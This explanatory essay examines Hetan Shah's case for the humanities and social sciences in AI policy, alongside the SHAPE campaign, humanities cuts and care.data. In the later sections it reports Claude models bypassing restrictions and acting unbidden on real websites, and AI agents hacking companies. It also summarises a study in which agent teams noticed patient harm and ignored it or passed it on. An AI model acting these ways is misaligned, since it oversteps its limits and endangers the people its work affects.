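# Hetan Shah on the humanities and social sciences in AI policy, and the SHAPE campaign

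## Hetan Shah, the British Academy and the SHAPE campaign

Hetan Shah has been chief executive of the British Academy, the UK's national body for the humanities and social sciences, since February 2020. He argues that technical experts cannot govern artificial intelligence (AI) or use it well on their own, because its success depends on people, institutions and public consent. The subjects that study these things long went by clumsy initials such as AHSS (arts, humanities and social sciences). In 2020 a group of British academic and arts bodies gave them a new collective name, SHAPE (Social sciences, Humanities and the Arts for People and the Economy). The name is a deliberate counterpart to STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics).

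Shah came to the Academy from statistics and data policy. He was executive director of the Royal Statistical Society from 2011 to 2019. He also helped found the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that works to make data and AI benefit society, and was its vice chair from 2018 to 2022. Since 2024 he has sat on the board of the National Audit Office, which scrutinises government spending. In July 2026 the London School of Economics (LSE) made him a visiting professor at its Data Science Institute. Shah said in LSE's *Hetan Shah, Chief Executive of the British Academy, joins DSI* (2026) that a "social science perspective on these tools" was critical if AI was to benefit the public.

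The Academy dates from 1902. It elects leading scholars as fellows, funds research and advises on policy. Most of its income comes from government grants. In 2022 the business department supplied £49.3 million of its £51.7 million in charitable income, and trading and other sources brought in about £2.6 million more. Its president, Susan Smith (2026), said in *A statement from the President of the British Academy* that it invests more than £50 million a year in research and talent. The Academy therefore has a stake in the standing of the subjects it speaks for, and its criticism of how ministers treat universities is directed at its main funder.

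### A counterpart to STEM

The SHAPE campaign launched in June 2020. Reports at the time differed over who led it. Marketing Gazette's *Shape campaign* (2020) named LSE as the leader, while ArtsProfessional's *What happened to STEAM* named LSE and Arts Council England, the public body that funds the arts, as joint leaders, with the British Academy as a partner. The Academy of Social Sciences was also a founder. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which distributes most government research money, supported the campaign, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Research drive seeks to shape a better society* (2020).

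Much of the credit belongs to Julia Black, a law professor at LSE and later president of the British Academy (2021 to 2025). In an interview for Futurum Careers' *STEM, STEAM and now SHAPE*, she traced the idea to the period around Brexit, when universities had to argue for their research funding and her counterparts elsewhere kept using examples from STEM. She said politicians like "pills and widgets", whereas her own colleagues produce ideas and interpretations that other scholars will always contest: "So, we always look like we're squabbling!" She invited academies, research councils and sympathisers to a breakfast at LSE to test the idea of a shared name, and a creative agency then came up with SHAPE.

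Black's *SHAPE* (2020), in Social Science Space, listed three aims for the campaign: to explain what these subjects are, to illustrate their value, and to encourage people to study them and build careers on them. Black's *Becoming SHAPE* (2022) added a fourth, to include as many people as possible. The partners also hoped that the rebranding would attract research funding, ArtsProfessional reported, and an information pack said that the campaign might ask supporters to lobby parliamentarians. Supporters who disliked "economy" could read the final E as "environment", according to the pack.

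Advocates of the arts had already been promoting STEAM, which is STEM with an A for arts, for some years. At SHAPE's launch, Shah explained why the Academy wanted something else. He told ArtsProfessional that STEAM "never really took off" and that the arts were "much more than just an add-on to STEM". Black went further, pointing out that STEAM includes art and design but leaves out the social sciences and the rest of the humanities. Her example was net zero, the goal of ending a country's net greenhouse gas emissions. Reaching it will take well-designed technology as well as political, economic and behavioural change, and adding the arts to STEM does little to help a minister understand those changes.

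The campaign is easy to confuse with Shape the Future, a project the Academy launched the same spring, in May 2020, to collect scholars' ideas for rebuilding society after Covid-19. "In crisis, there is opportunity to rethink the way we do things," Shah said in the British Academy announcement. *Shape the Future* (Morgan Jones, Abrams and Lahiri, 2020) describes the project in a hundred pages of the Academy's journal. Its subtitle has the word SHAPE in capitals, which probably added to the confusion. The project was about the pandemic, while the SHAPE campaign was an open-ended attempt to change how people talk about a group of subjects.

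### Doubts about the name

Within a day or so, on Monday 22 June, a reader of Wonkhe, a higher education website that had carried a launch article, commented that SHAPE was "already dead". That was premature, since by 2022 Black could point to universities, museums, journalists and members of Parliament who used the term, and to Oxford University Press, which had organised part of its strategy around it. The Academy now runs a SHAPE Observatory to monitor the health of the subjects, and it held its first SHAPE conference in 2025.

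But most of these adopters already had reason to care. The evidence that the campaign has changed anyone's mind is weaker. The best evidence comes from a pilot in eight schools across the UK's four nations, which Futurum Careers described. Pupils aged 12 to 14 took part in workshops that examined trains, masks and shoes from the viewpoint of several SHAPE subjects. Afterwards, 67 per cent said they were more interested in learning about those subjects, and 58 per cent said they were more likely to take them after the age of 16. The reported results include no comparison group and no record of what the pupils went on to choose. They also concern the workshops, which might have worked as well without the SHAPE name.

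A different worry is that the acronym does harm. Miah (2022), in *After 30 years of STEM, it is time to move on*, argued that STEM had created a hierarchy of knowledge in which some subjects lost standing, first in education and then in society. He thought new alliances of subjects would repeat the mistake by excluding or demoting others. He wanted universities to build programmes that cross subject boundaries, and he called the "acronym wars" misguided. He acknowledged that SHAPE's advocates were careful not to present it as a competitor to STEM.

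In launch week, Black told the Observer, "We are not setting up Shape in opposition to Stem" (quoted in LSE's *Professor Julia Black on new scheme to promote arts, humanities*, 2020). She said the aim was to establish equality for subjects that people dismissed as soft. Black (2025), in *We must double down on the values*, still held this view, telling the first SHAPE conference that SHAPE and STEM "must stand together". The British Academy has acted on it too, announcing a campaign about joint work between the disciplines in *New communications campaign celebrates collaboration between SHAPE and STEM* (2023).

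This settles what the founders intended, but Miah objects to the effect labels have once people start sorting by them, and good intentions do little to answer that. Black makes a stronger argument, that STEM subjects are just as varied and prone to faction as hers but a shared brand has let them hide it. If the division already exists and only one side has a name, naming the other may do little harm. Neither Black nor Miah offers data on whether the SHAPE name has made collaboration easier or harder.

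### Counting mentions, papers and partners

The campaign rests on the claim that government overlooks these subjects. Draux, Fane and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the importance of SHAPE to the UK research ecosystem*, tried to measure this by counting words in six government strategy documents from 2019 to 2023, almost 350 pages in all. "Technology" appeared 594 times, "innovation" 383 times, and "science" and "scientist" together 242 times. Ethics, governance and regulation were mentioned 113 times in total, and the SHAPE disciplines once.

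The figure is striking but a weak measurement, because the paper does not list the search terms behind that single mention. A search for the acronym would give a very different result from a search for "economics", "law" and "history". One of the six documents dates from 2019, before the acronym existed. Several are strategies for science and technology, so they were bound to use the word "technology" often. A fairer test would compare mentions of SHAPE disciplines with mentions of STEM disciplines such as physics or chemistry, which may also be rare. The count does show that the drafters did not habitually think of these subjects as a group worth naming, but not how much money the subjects received or whether their scholars advised on the text. The 113 mentions of ethics, governance and regulation suggest that the documents covered some of the subjects' concerns while barely mentioning the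 subjects themselves.

The rest of the study assesses the strength of UK research in these fields. It uses Dimensions, a database of publications, and sorts the contents by a standard classification of research fields. Economics, law, psychology, education and design are classed as SHAPE, while computing and health sciences are classed as STEM. Credit for each paper is divided among its authors' countries, so a paper by one British and one French author counts half for each. On this basis the UK produces around 7 per cent of the world's SHAPE research, ranking third, and around 4 per cent of its STEM research, ranking fourth. British SHAPE papers drew about 10 per cent of the world's citations in their fields in 2024, against about 7 per cent for STEM. The UK's share of citations in policy documents and in patents was also higher for SHAPE than for STEM.

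To estimate influence, Draux and colleagues built a network of countries for each year, weighting the link between two countries by the number of papers they wrote together. They then calculated each country's eigenvector centrality, which is high for a country that writes many papers with other high-scoring countries. If A_ij is the number of papers that countries i and j wrote together, the scores x satisfy λx_i = Σ_j A_ij x_j, where λ is a constant for the whole network. In recent years the UK has scored roughly level with China in STEM, but well ahead of China and much closer to the United States in SHAPE.

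The last analysis covers papers from 2013 to 2022 with at least one author from a university and one from a company. It measures how often a country's universities worked with foreign firms, and how often its firms worked with foreign universities. For SHAPE research, both proportions were above half in every country compared, and the UK compared better with the others than it did for research as a whole. The analysis takes this as a sign that partners abroad value British work highly. It could also mean that there are too few partners at home.

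The measures make a decent case that the UK is unusually strong in these subjects. But English is the language of international research and the policy archive leans towards Western countries, as the authors acknowledge, and both make Britain look stronger. The UK's share of world SHAPE output has also fallen, from just over 10 per cent a decade earlier. The British Academy paid for the study and three of its eight authors work there, while four work for Digital Science, which owns the database. A large share of the world's citations is also not evidence that a government would handle technology better if it listened to the people cited.

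### AI and the cuts to the humanities

Shah added to the argument in *We need humanities more than ever in the age of AI*, a Financial Times article published no later than July 2026. He wrote that AI is rapidly getting better at well-defined problems with plenty of data, so it is "plausible" that employers will value what the humanities teach, such as critical and creative thinking, more highly. He quoted Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who expects the study of the humanities to be "more important than ever". He thought it would be ironic if universities cut these subjects just as demand for them rose.

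The claim is plausible, but the remark by Amodei, who studied literature, is one executive's opinion. The Irish Times' *Humans may be on the way out* (2026) treated it with some amusement because it came from an industry that had spent decades dismissing such degrees. Times Higher Education's *The AI era is exactly the wrong time* relays an anecdotal report that one finance firm now prefers humanities students to "AI-native" STEM graduates. The same article challenges data from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, an economic research institute, that place business, computing and law among the degrees with high financial returns. It reasonably objects that the institute did not try to model the effect of AI. Those returns could therefore change, but the objection doesn't show that employers will turn to humanities graduates.

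Employer surveys support Shah's prediction less than they seem to. In a survey that Times Higher Education cites in support of arts and humanities teaching, US employers most want critical thinking, communication, professionalism, teamwork and adaptability, but engineering graduates may have these skills too. Times Higher Education's *Humanities and arts degrees disappearing in parts of UK* mentions research finding that SHAPE and STEM graduates have similar career success, but SHAPE includes economists and lawyers, and the finding covers careers only up to now. AI systems also write, translate and summarise, which is a good part of what employers have hired humanities graduates to do. Shah's prediction holds only if the judgement behind such work gains more value than the work itself loses, and none of this evidence addresses that question.

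His account of the cuts is better supported. The Academy's maps show "cold spots", places where a student would have to travel more than a commutable distance to take a given subject. The British Academy's *Mapping SHAPE provision in UK higher education* sets that distance at 60 kilometres from a university. The measure is crude, since it ignores transport links and some of the 60-kilometre circles cross the sea between South Wales and south-west England, but the pattern is clear enough. The British Academy's *University course closures leave students unable to study many SHAPE subjects* (2025) found cold spots across parts of the North, South West and East of England and large areas of Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland. Student numbers in modern languages had nearly halved since 2011. Cullen's *Subject cold spots are growing. We need to address the root causes* records that the last degree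 in English literature and language in Cumbria, Wordsworth's home county, admitted its final students in 2023–24.

Shah is concerned that a subject that disappears from a region may become a preserve of the wealthy. Nearly a third of prospective students intend to live at home while they study, he wrote, and they are often the poorest. Nationally, enrolments across SHAPE were 7 per cent higher in 2024–25 than in 2011–12, by Cullen's figures. But in the latest year history grew by 6 per cent in the Russell Group, an association of large research universities, and shrank by 5 per cent elsewhere. History students are increasingly studying at a smaller set of universities, and those who can't move may not have one nearby.

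Shah also wrote that the number of early-career humanities academics had fallen by 20 per cent over the past decade. The figure comes from the Academy's analysis of staff records, *Pathways for early career SHAPE academics are in decline*, in which Thornborough, Roblero and Cullen measured the fall over eight years, from 2016/17, when the decline began, to 2024/25. Over the longer period from 2012/13, they found drops of 32 per cent in history, 19 per cent in English and 57 per cent in French. The number of history professors rose by 23 per cent over the same period, so the losses fell on people trying to enter the profession. Early-career posts in the social sciences grew by 22 per cent between 2016/17 and 2023/24, then fell by 8 per cent in a single year. A total for SHAPE as a whole would have almost completely hidden the long decline in the humanities, which is a drawback of grouping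 such different subjects under one name.

Shah attributed the closures to university finances rather than to a market eliminating weak departments. Universities cross-subsidise their activities, he explained, and two of their main sources of income have shrunk because there are fewer high-paying international students and inflation has reduced the value of domestic tuition fees. As a result, some top-ranked humanities departments are closing through no fault of their own. This is in tension with the hopeful half of his article, because if university finances are causing the closures, departments might close even if employers become as enthusiastic about humanities graduates as he predicts.

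## Why Shah says technical expertise is not enough

Shah first made his case against relying on technical experts alone in reply to a job advertisement. In January 2020 Dominic Cummings, chief adviser to Prime Minister Boris Johnson, used his blog to recruit staff for Downing Street. He put mathematicians, physicists, computer scientists and data scientists near the top of his list, and gave them papers to read on subjects such as machine-learning forecasts and the frequency of wars. Cummings, who had studied history at Oxford, said he wanted "genuine cognitive diversity" and no more drivel about identity from "Oxbridge humanities graduates".

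Shah answered on 15 January, shortly before he joined the British Academy, in a Nature article titled "Global problems need social science". He supported part of the plan because he also wanted more people in government who understood data, but he argued that data and the natural sciences could not solve the world's big problems on their own.

Cummings had been less narrow than this exchange suggests. He also wanted economists, policy experts and artists, and he cited two psychologists, Robert Cialdini and Philip Tetlock. But his economists needed "very strong maths", and he mentioned no anthropologists, sociologists or lawyers. The Institute for Government's *A No10 data science unit could create more problems than it solves* supports Shah on the practical point. It discusses the unit that Downing Street later created and warns that the unit's analysts would need subject experts to help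 them understand the limits of their data.

Shah (2026) applied the argument to AI in *Why AI will fail without the humanities and social sciences*, an essay for UKRI's newsletter. Together, the two pieces rest on three premises: that problems which look technical often have social causes, that people usually underrate adoption and overrate invention, and that AI raises questions which other disciplines have studied for centuries. If all three hold, a government that consults only technical experts will miss much of what determines whether AI does any good.

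### Technical problems with social causes

Shah's examples in Nature came largely from health. During the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, many people caught the virus at funerals, because mourners washed and touched the highly infectious bodies. Doctors could explain the danger, but when strangers in protective suits took bodies away, some families hid their dead. Anthropologists who understood what the rites meant helped health workers and communities agree on safe burials that families would accept.

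Vaccine hesitancy, the reluctance to accept available vaccines, is a similar case. The World Health Organization named it one of ten threats to global health in 2019. Even a vaccine that performed well in trials does not immunize people who refuse it. According to the summary in Research Impact Canada's *Global problems need social science*, Shah extended the point to mental illness, where treatment depends on circumstances such as poverty and homelessness, and to environmental damage, which invention alone will not repair.

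His best-measured example is a tuberculosis trial in Moldova. Effective drugs exist, but patients typically have to take them for six months, long after they feel well. WHO guidelines therefore recommended that a doctor or nurse watch each patient take the daily dose, which in Moldova meant a daily trip to a clinic. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British organisation that applies behavioural science to policy, worked with the health ministry and others on an alternative in which patients filmed themselves taking their pills and sent the video to a health worker.

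The researchers randomly assigned 99 patients to clinic visits and 98 to video. In each two-week period, the clinic group missed an average of 5.24 days of observed treatment and the video group 1.29. Patients who used video also saved about 58 hours and €25 over the course of treatment. In its summary, BIT reports observed adherence of 44 per cent for the clinic group and 84 per cent for the video group. Those percentages do not match the missed days if all fourteen days count, so the two reports probably use different denominators, but both show a large improvement.

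The trial supports Shah's premise because random assignment makes it likely that the change of method caused the difference. However, it measured only observed adherence, so a patient who skipped the clinic and took the pills at home counted as having missed a day. Some of the gain may therefore have come from better recording. The researchers found no significant difference in treatment success and some evidence of more side effects in the video group. The remedy was also a piece of technology, so the solution required both recognising that the daily journey was the obstacle and providing a way round it.

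A few examples can show that some problems that look technical have social causes, but not how often social scientists find those causes or know what to do about them. Shah chose successes, as anyone would in a short article. In *Should social science be more solution-oriented?*, the sociologist Duncan Watts argues that social scientists have produced a huge number of theories about human behaviour but have done much less to reconcile the contradictions between them. This is a reason to worry about the cases Shah left out, because with enough theories to choose from, a scholar can nearly always find one that fits an event after it has happened.

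One of Shah's later examples has this weakness. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, he said in Social Science Space's *Hetan Shah on Social Science and the Pandemic* (2020) that panic buying of toilet paper would not have surprised anthropologists, who had long known from work such as Mary Douglas's that cleanliness and security have symbolic importance in a crisis. That may be true, but the knowledge would have helped a minister only if someone had offered it beforehand. He gave a better example from digital contact tracing, which used phones to warn people that they had been near an infected person. The people most vulnerable to Covid were also the least likely to own a smartphone. Planners could check this before they relied on an app, and it directly affected whether the app would protect those who most needed it.

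Watts's remedy is for social scientists to start from practical problems and work back to theory, and the Moldova trial roughly fits that approach. His criticism therefore applies more to some social science than to Shah's premise, which requires only that such research help often enough to be worth consulting.

The examples give weaker support to the case for the humanities. They draw on work by anthropologists, psychologists and behavioural researchers, and the Nature article's title mentioned only social science. By 2026 Shah was making the claim for the humanities as well. The humanities scholars he cited were the philosopher Onora O'Neill, on the difference between trust and trustworthiness, and the historian David Edgerton, on adoption. Both supply ways of framing a decision, which may be valuable but are much harder to measure than a missed dose.

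In the University of Edinburgh's *Why the Humanities must shape the future of AI*, Drew Hemment, a professor there, makes a more direct case for the humanities. He argues that language models produce something closer to literature than to traditional computation but capture human meaning and cultural variety poorly, so people who study interpretation should help build them. He notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek hired humanists to work on its models. His proposal would give the humanities a part in designing AI as well as in judging its effects. Hemment doesn't compare models built with and without such help, so the proposal is reasonable but still needs testing.

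### Invention and adoption

Shah took his second premise from Edgerton, whom he credited with showing that people overestimate the importance of invention and underestimate the role of adoption. Edgerton (2008), in *The Shock of the Old*, complains that histories of technology are mostly lists of first appearances, such as flight in 1903 and nuclear power in 1945. A history of use would look different, because a technology typically reaches its greatest use decades after its invention. Steam power, for example, is associated with the early industrial revolution but was more important in 1900 than in 1800, both absolutely and relative to other sources of power. Edgerton also argues that a country's record of innovation does not determine its economic success, since the most innovative nations of the twentieth century were not the fastest growing.

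Edgerton does not simply replace invention with use as the measure of importance. People use paper clips everywhere, but could manage well enough with staples. He adopts a test from economic historians:

significance = net benefit of using the technology − net benefit of using the best alternative

Robert Fogel applied this test to American railways. He compared them with canals and horse-drawn wagons and estimated that they had raised US economic output in 1890 by less than 5 per cent. Without railways, the country would have reached the same output a year or two later. By the same test, an AI system that drafts a million letters matters only to the extent that they are better or cheaper than the letters people would have sent without it.

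This is good support for Shah's advice that organisations should think about workflow, skills and the older computer systems AI must fit into. A hospital that buys an excellent diagnostic system but leaves its appointments process unchanged may gain very little. But the importance of adoption does not show who should manage it. Edgerton points out that most scientists and engineers have always worked mainly on operating and maintaining things rather than inventing them, and much of the knowledge needed to make a new system work with an old database is engineering knowledge. Shah's argument therefore also depends on the claim that engineers tend to miss some of the obstacles, and his evidence for this comes from cases such as the smartphone figures.

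Edgerton's argument is also hard to use in support of wide adoption as a goal. He objects to treating "resistance to new technology" as a problem for psychologists and sociologists to solve. Nobody can accept every invention, so choosing one means resisting others, and in his words, "Resistance is required." Vaccine hesitancy fits the older view, in which experts know the right answer and social scientists help persuade people to accept it. Shah's 2026 essay is closer to Edgerton's position, because Shah wants the public to help decide what role AI should have, which leaves room for people to refuse some uses.

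Shah then went further than Edgerton, claiming that AI's hardest problems are "no longer about capability" and now lie in how people deploy it, the institutions around it and whether the public accepts it as legitimate. Edgerton's history does not establish this, because a technology can depend heavily on adoption while its hardest problems remain technical. A new drug, for example, may need both a better molecule and patients willing to take it.

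The statement also leaves out alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's Claude models bypassed restrictions or took actions on real websites that they should not have taken. A better-run institution might catch such behaviour sooner or limit the harm, but it would not supply a training method that prevents it. Near the start of his essay, Shah mentioned similar incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, hacked into companies. He presented them as a cause of public concern, not as an unsolved technical problem.

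In Shah's defence, alignment is not quite a matter of capability, since a highly capable model can still do the wrong thing. His sentence may therefore be true as a remark about what AI can do, but it is an incomplete ranking of AI's hardest problems. It leaves out alignment, which matters because that is where technical researchers have the strongest claim to be indispensable.

### Old questions and new systems

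Shah also argued that many of the major questions about AI are "old questions in new clothing". He asked how labour markets absorb technological change, how to govern institutions that make decisions about people, what language does and does not encode, and how technology can help those who are worst off. He wrote that philosophy, history, economics, linguistics and law have centuries of accumulated knowledge about such questions.

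Shah was surely right that people were asking these questions before chatbots appeared. A council that uses software to decide who receives a benefit still has to give reasons and hear appeals, and lawyers know a good deal about both. Edgerton gives further reason to be suspicious of anyone who calls a technology wholly unprecedented. Enthusiasts promised that steamships, radio, aircraft and the internet would each bring peace by drawing people together, and the promise stayed convincing because they forgot the earlier ones.

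AI may still require new answers to questions these disciplines have studied before. Economists learned how labour markets absorb machines by studying ones that took over some tasks and left others to people. A system that can learn most of the remaining tasks might break that pattern. Law has rules for people who act and for products that fail, but an AI agent that chooses its own steps and takes one nobody planned does not fit neatly into either category. Past exaggeration about new technologies is a reason to be cautious about such claims, but it does not settle whether systems that act for themselves differ in important ways.

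Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) come close to testing this in *Aligning AI Teams*. They asked why a group of AI agents can behave less safely than a single agent running on the same model, and looked for the answer in diffusion of responsibility, an idea from social psychology. In John Darley and Bibb Latané's 1968 experiments on bystanders, people who heard what seemed to be a stranger having a seizure were less likely to help if they believed that others could hear it too. Srinivasan and colleagues also drew on Diane Vaughan's sociological study of the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and on economists' models of why organisations fail.

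In their main experiment, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients should be treated for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents worked from 400 artificial patient records, and the researchers tested the finished program on 100 more, of which 28 were sepsis cases. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents were told to catch at least 95 per cent of the sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so they had to choose between safety and savings. A program that stayed within budget could treat only 14 of the 100 patients and would miss at least half the sepsis cases, while one that caught 27 of the 28 would cost at least $1,445 per patient.

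In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Claude models. On Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's did. The gap was about 35 points on two other models and 5 points or less on the remaining two.

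To find out why, the researchers had another AI model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Agents in teams did all three less often. Some saw the harm and ignored it, explained it away or left it to a colleague. The researchers then used regression, a statistical method for separating the influence of several factors, to estimate how much this behaviour accounted for. Across all five models, a single agent scored 0.241 higher than a team on a safety scale from 0 to 1. Once the regression took account of testing, noticing and fixing, the advantage fell to 0.039. The share explained is

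(0.241 − 0.039) / 0.241 ≈ 84 per cent

That percentage is weaker evidence than the overall gap. The researchers assigned the arrangements at random, so they could attribute the gap to working in a team. But they didn't control whether the agents tested or fixed the program, so something else might have affected both that behaviour and the safety score.

The remedies they tried make the comparison with human organisations more convincing. Telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help, nor did having them review one another's work. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, raised the safety score by 0.264 over the ordinary team. Adding a written safety specification from the manager raised the gain to 0.318. The specification seems to have worked differently, by making the agents more cautious, since on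 its own it had almost no effect on how often they tested the program or noticed harm.

The idea had less support in a second experiment, where agents built a news recommender and had to trade readership against misinformation. Teams again did worse than single agents, but the three behaviours explained only about 16 per cent of the difference, and that share was not statistically significant. Mythos Preview, which had shown the largest gap on sepsis, now had the smallest, at 3 points. Combining a safety lead with a safety document still recovered about two-thirds of the average loss. In a third set of tasks, writing consultancy proposals, an agent with independent authority over ethics raised teams running on Claude Opus 4.1 above the single-agent standard.

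The study supports Shah's argument in two ways. First, the researchers knew where to look for a fault in AI systems because of an idea that psychologists had developed from experiments on people, so at least some old knowledge applies to systems that act for themselves. Second, the fault lay partly in how the researchers had organised the agents, since the same model behaved more safely alone or under a clear line of authority. That is a fairly literal institutional problem, and on the sepsis task it affected the most capable model most.

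The transfer is only partial, though. Human bystanders may hold back because they fear embarrassment or expect to share the blame, whereas Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that their agents may have been keeping to their assigned tasks, as their training encourages. Because the causes may differ, a remedy that works on one group could fail on the other. All five models came from Anthropic, where two of the four authors work, so other companies' models may behave differently. The study again drew its ideas from the social sciences and offers no comparable evidence for history or philosophy.

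It also required people who could build the software, run well over a thousand trials and analyse the results. This fits Shah's argument, because he has never proposed replacing technical experts. In 2020 he welcomed data scientists into government, and three months later he told Social Science Space that politicians' new closeness to scientists was "generally" a very good thing. He added that there was no single thing called "The Science", meaning that ministers should expect experts to disagree and listen to more than one kind. In 2026 he asked that research funders leave room for every discipline to contribute.

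The title of the UKRI essay says that AI "will fail" without the humanities and social sciences, but Shah ends with a much milder claim, that disciplines working together increase the chances that technology will meet a range of human needs. The evidence from Moldova and the AI teams fits the milder claim. It gives no reason to think that every AI project without a social scientist will fail, and many narrow technical projects can do without one.

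## Trustworthiness, public voice and AI in public services

Shah has worked out his argument in most detail for public services, where people who dislike how a hospital or benefits office uses AI usually can't go elsewhere. He starts from a distinction between trust and trustworthiness taken from the philosopher Onora O'Neill, a former president of the British Academy. Trust is an attitude people have towards a person or institution, while trustworthiness is the actual competence, honesty and reliability of that person or institution. A patient can trust a charming surgeon who is incompetent, or distrust an excellent one who is brusque.

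In a June 2013 TEDx talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill put "trustworthiness before trust". Patients gain nothing from trusting incompetent surgeons more, so they need evidence that helps them place their trust well. O'Neill doubts that ticked boxes and league tables supply it. Most people judge by simpler signs, such as whether a doctor answers questions carefully and explains the limits of a treatment.

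In his UKRI essay, Shah concluded that a new technology and the systems around it have to deserve trust, and that urging people to trust the technology is not enough. Deserving trust takes good governance and clear rules on liability. If software misses a tumour on a scan, for example, somebody must be able to find out why, and the patient needs to know whether the hospital, the doctor or the supplier is responsible. Shah did not propose rules for deciding this, but he has repeatedly warned of another Post Office scandal. The Post Office prosecuted hundreds of branch managers over shortfalls that its faulty Horizon software had produced, and many of them spent years trying to clear their names.

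Someone independent also has to check that the software works. Shah complained in a 2025 lecture that independent evidence was very hard to find, according to Digital Health's *‘AI can’t just be overlaid on a failing health service’* (2025). He said companies put out "hyped press releases" and newspapers attacked the faults of particular models, with little in between.

### Social licence and care.data

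A legal technology can still fail if the public won't accept it. Shah calls this acceptance a "social licence", and his first example is genetically modified (GM) food. In 1996 British supermarkets began selling purée made from GM tomatoes. It was clearly labelled and cheaper than ordinary purée, and it sold well. GM soya then arrived from the United States mixed with conventional soya, so shoppers could not tell which processed foods contained it. By 1999, after protests and alarming press coverage, the big supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their own-brand products, even though regulators had approved them. Later scientific reviews found approved GM foods no more dangerous to eat than others, so the loss of social licence is poor evidence that a technology is unsafe.

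His second example, care.data, was a plan to copy the records of general practitioners (GPs) in England into a national database and link them with hospital records. Health planners and researchers would use the database, and approved outside organisations, including companies, could pay for access. Presser, Hruskova and colleagues describe how the scheme went wrong in *Care.data and access to UK health records*. NHS England announced it in 2013, and that August GPs learned they had eight weeks to tell their patients about it. One law required them to hand over the data, and another to inform patients first. According to *What actually happened with care.data?* by medConfidential, a group that campaigned against the scheme, the original idea had been to put up a poster in each surgery.

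In January 2014 NHS England sent an unaddressed leaflet to 26.5 million homes. An oversight panel had advised that it was unfit for purpose, but the text had already gone to the printers. The leaflet had no opt-out form, and some copies arrived inside takeaway menus. In a BBC poll of 860 adults, 29 per cent remembered receiving it.

A month later the Health and Social Care Information Centre, which was to hold the database, admitted selling patient data to insurance companies. NHS England postponed the scheme, and in April an audit showed that the centre had released data to 160 organisations, 56 of them private. NHS England then chose four areas for a pilot, but it had collected no GP data by January 2015, as its *Important information on data sharing opt out* (2015) confirmed. About 700,000 patients had told the centre not to share their information, but it disregarded their choice until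 April 2016, according to The Conversation's *Care.data has been scrapped but your health data could still be shared*. On 6 July 2016, the day Fiona Caldicott published a review of data security and consent, the government announced that it was closing the scheme, as Digital Health's *Care.data dumped after Caldicott review* (2016) reported.

Shah blames a lack of public engagement and a belief among care.data's backers that it was "just obviously good". Consultation did come late. The scheme's advisory group did not exist until two months after the launch, one of its members recalls in Understanding Patient Data's *New national data opt-out*, whereas the group for a later opt-out scheme was in place a year before launch. But opposition to care.data grew as people learned more about it. Even a perfect leaflet delivered to everyone would not have undone the sales to insurers, made the centre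 respect the opt-outs or reconciled the two laws, so much of the distrust was, in O'Neill's terms, well placed.

Caldicott found public support for using patient data to improve the NHS, according to ITPro's *NHS axes care.data scheme*. Early consultation might have saved a version of the scheme if its managers had been willing to give something up, such as commercial access. Shah uses "engagement" to mean letting the public change the design, and in that sense his explanation is right. It would be too weak if engagement meant only explaining the design better.

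### Advice for hospitals and councils

Shah turned these concerns into practical advice twice. His New Statesman article *Tony Blair is wrong* (Shah, 2024), published that October, answered the former prime minister's calls to unleash AI on public services. In February 2025 he gave the annual lecture of the Health Foundation, a charity, and summarised it in *How do we make a success of Artificial Intelligence in health?* There he urged officials to start by asking what would best solve their problem, and said they often needed to make better use of existing technology rather than find something new.

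His most specific proposal is a central service that tests AI tools for the whole NHS. At present each NHS trust, the body that runs a group of hospitals or other services, tends to test products for itself. Shah wanted a "one and done" approach, according to Healthcare Management's *Missing parts*, with quick approval for useful, low-risk tools and closer examination of the rest. He also wanted more statisticians involved, because there was "a lot of junk science out there". Central testing would save much duplicated work, but it is in tension with his own view that technology succeeds or fails depending on the people who use it and the setting it is used in. A tool that reads scans well in one hospital may do worse in another with older machines or different patients. Each trust would therefore still have to check that a tool works there, though a central body could establish that it works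 at all.

Shah calls data "the unsexy cousin of AI" and wants government to fix its data and basic IT before expecting much from new tools. A few years before his article, thousands of NHS computers were still running Windows XP, which the service should have abandoned in 2014. He also told the Health Foundation audience that government had to "solve the issue" of GPs being data controllers, which makes each practice legally responsible for its patients' records. This responsibility makes records harder to link, but it also obliged GPs to tell their patients about care.data and gave them grounds to resist the scheme. A reform that removed it would need to replace it with another safeguard.

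Shah would start with dull back-office work, where mistakes usually do less harm than in decisions about treatment or benefits. He would also consult the people who use a service before redesigning it, partly because many of them are not online. He wrote that one in five people with household incomes under £25,000 never use the internet, rising to almost a third of disabled people and almost half of people aged 65 and over. His wording leaves it unclear whether the last two figures cover everyone in those groups or only those on low incomes. Either way, a service that moves to an app will lose some of the people who most need it, and the data used to train AI may also represent them badly.

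Shah advises schools, councils and NHS trusts to band together when buying AI, avoid contracts that lock them in to one supplier, and remember that technology companies badly want the data the state holds. Public bodies could use that data to negotiate better terms. This makes commercial sense, but care.data shows the danger. Patients who objected when insurers bought hospital records may also object when a technology company gets them as part of a contract, however good the price. They would need a say in the deal as well as in the design of the service.

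### The housing benefit algorithm

Shah's example of misplaced faith in automation is an algorithm that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) used to flag high-risk benefit claims. Two-thirds of the flagged claims were legitimate. The claims were for housing benefit, which helps people on low incomes pay their rent. The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reports that more than 200,000 people faced needless checks over three years. The tool did not use AI or machine learning. DWP's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative* (2021) describes statistical equations that score claims using details including the claimant's age, gender, savings, tenancy and number of dependants. DWP marked the 400,000 claims with the highest scores, and council staff reviewed them by asking claimants for evidence.

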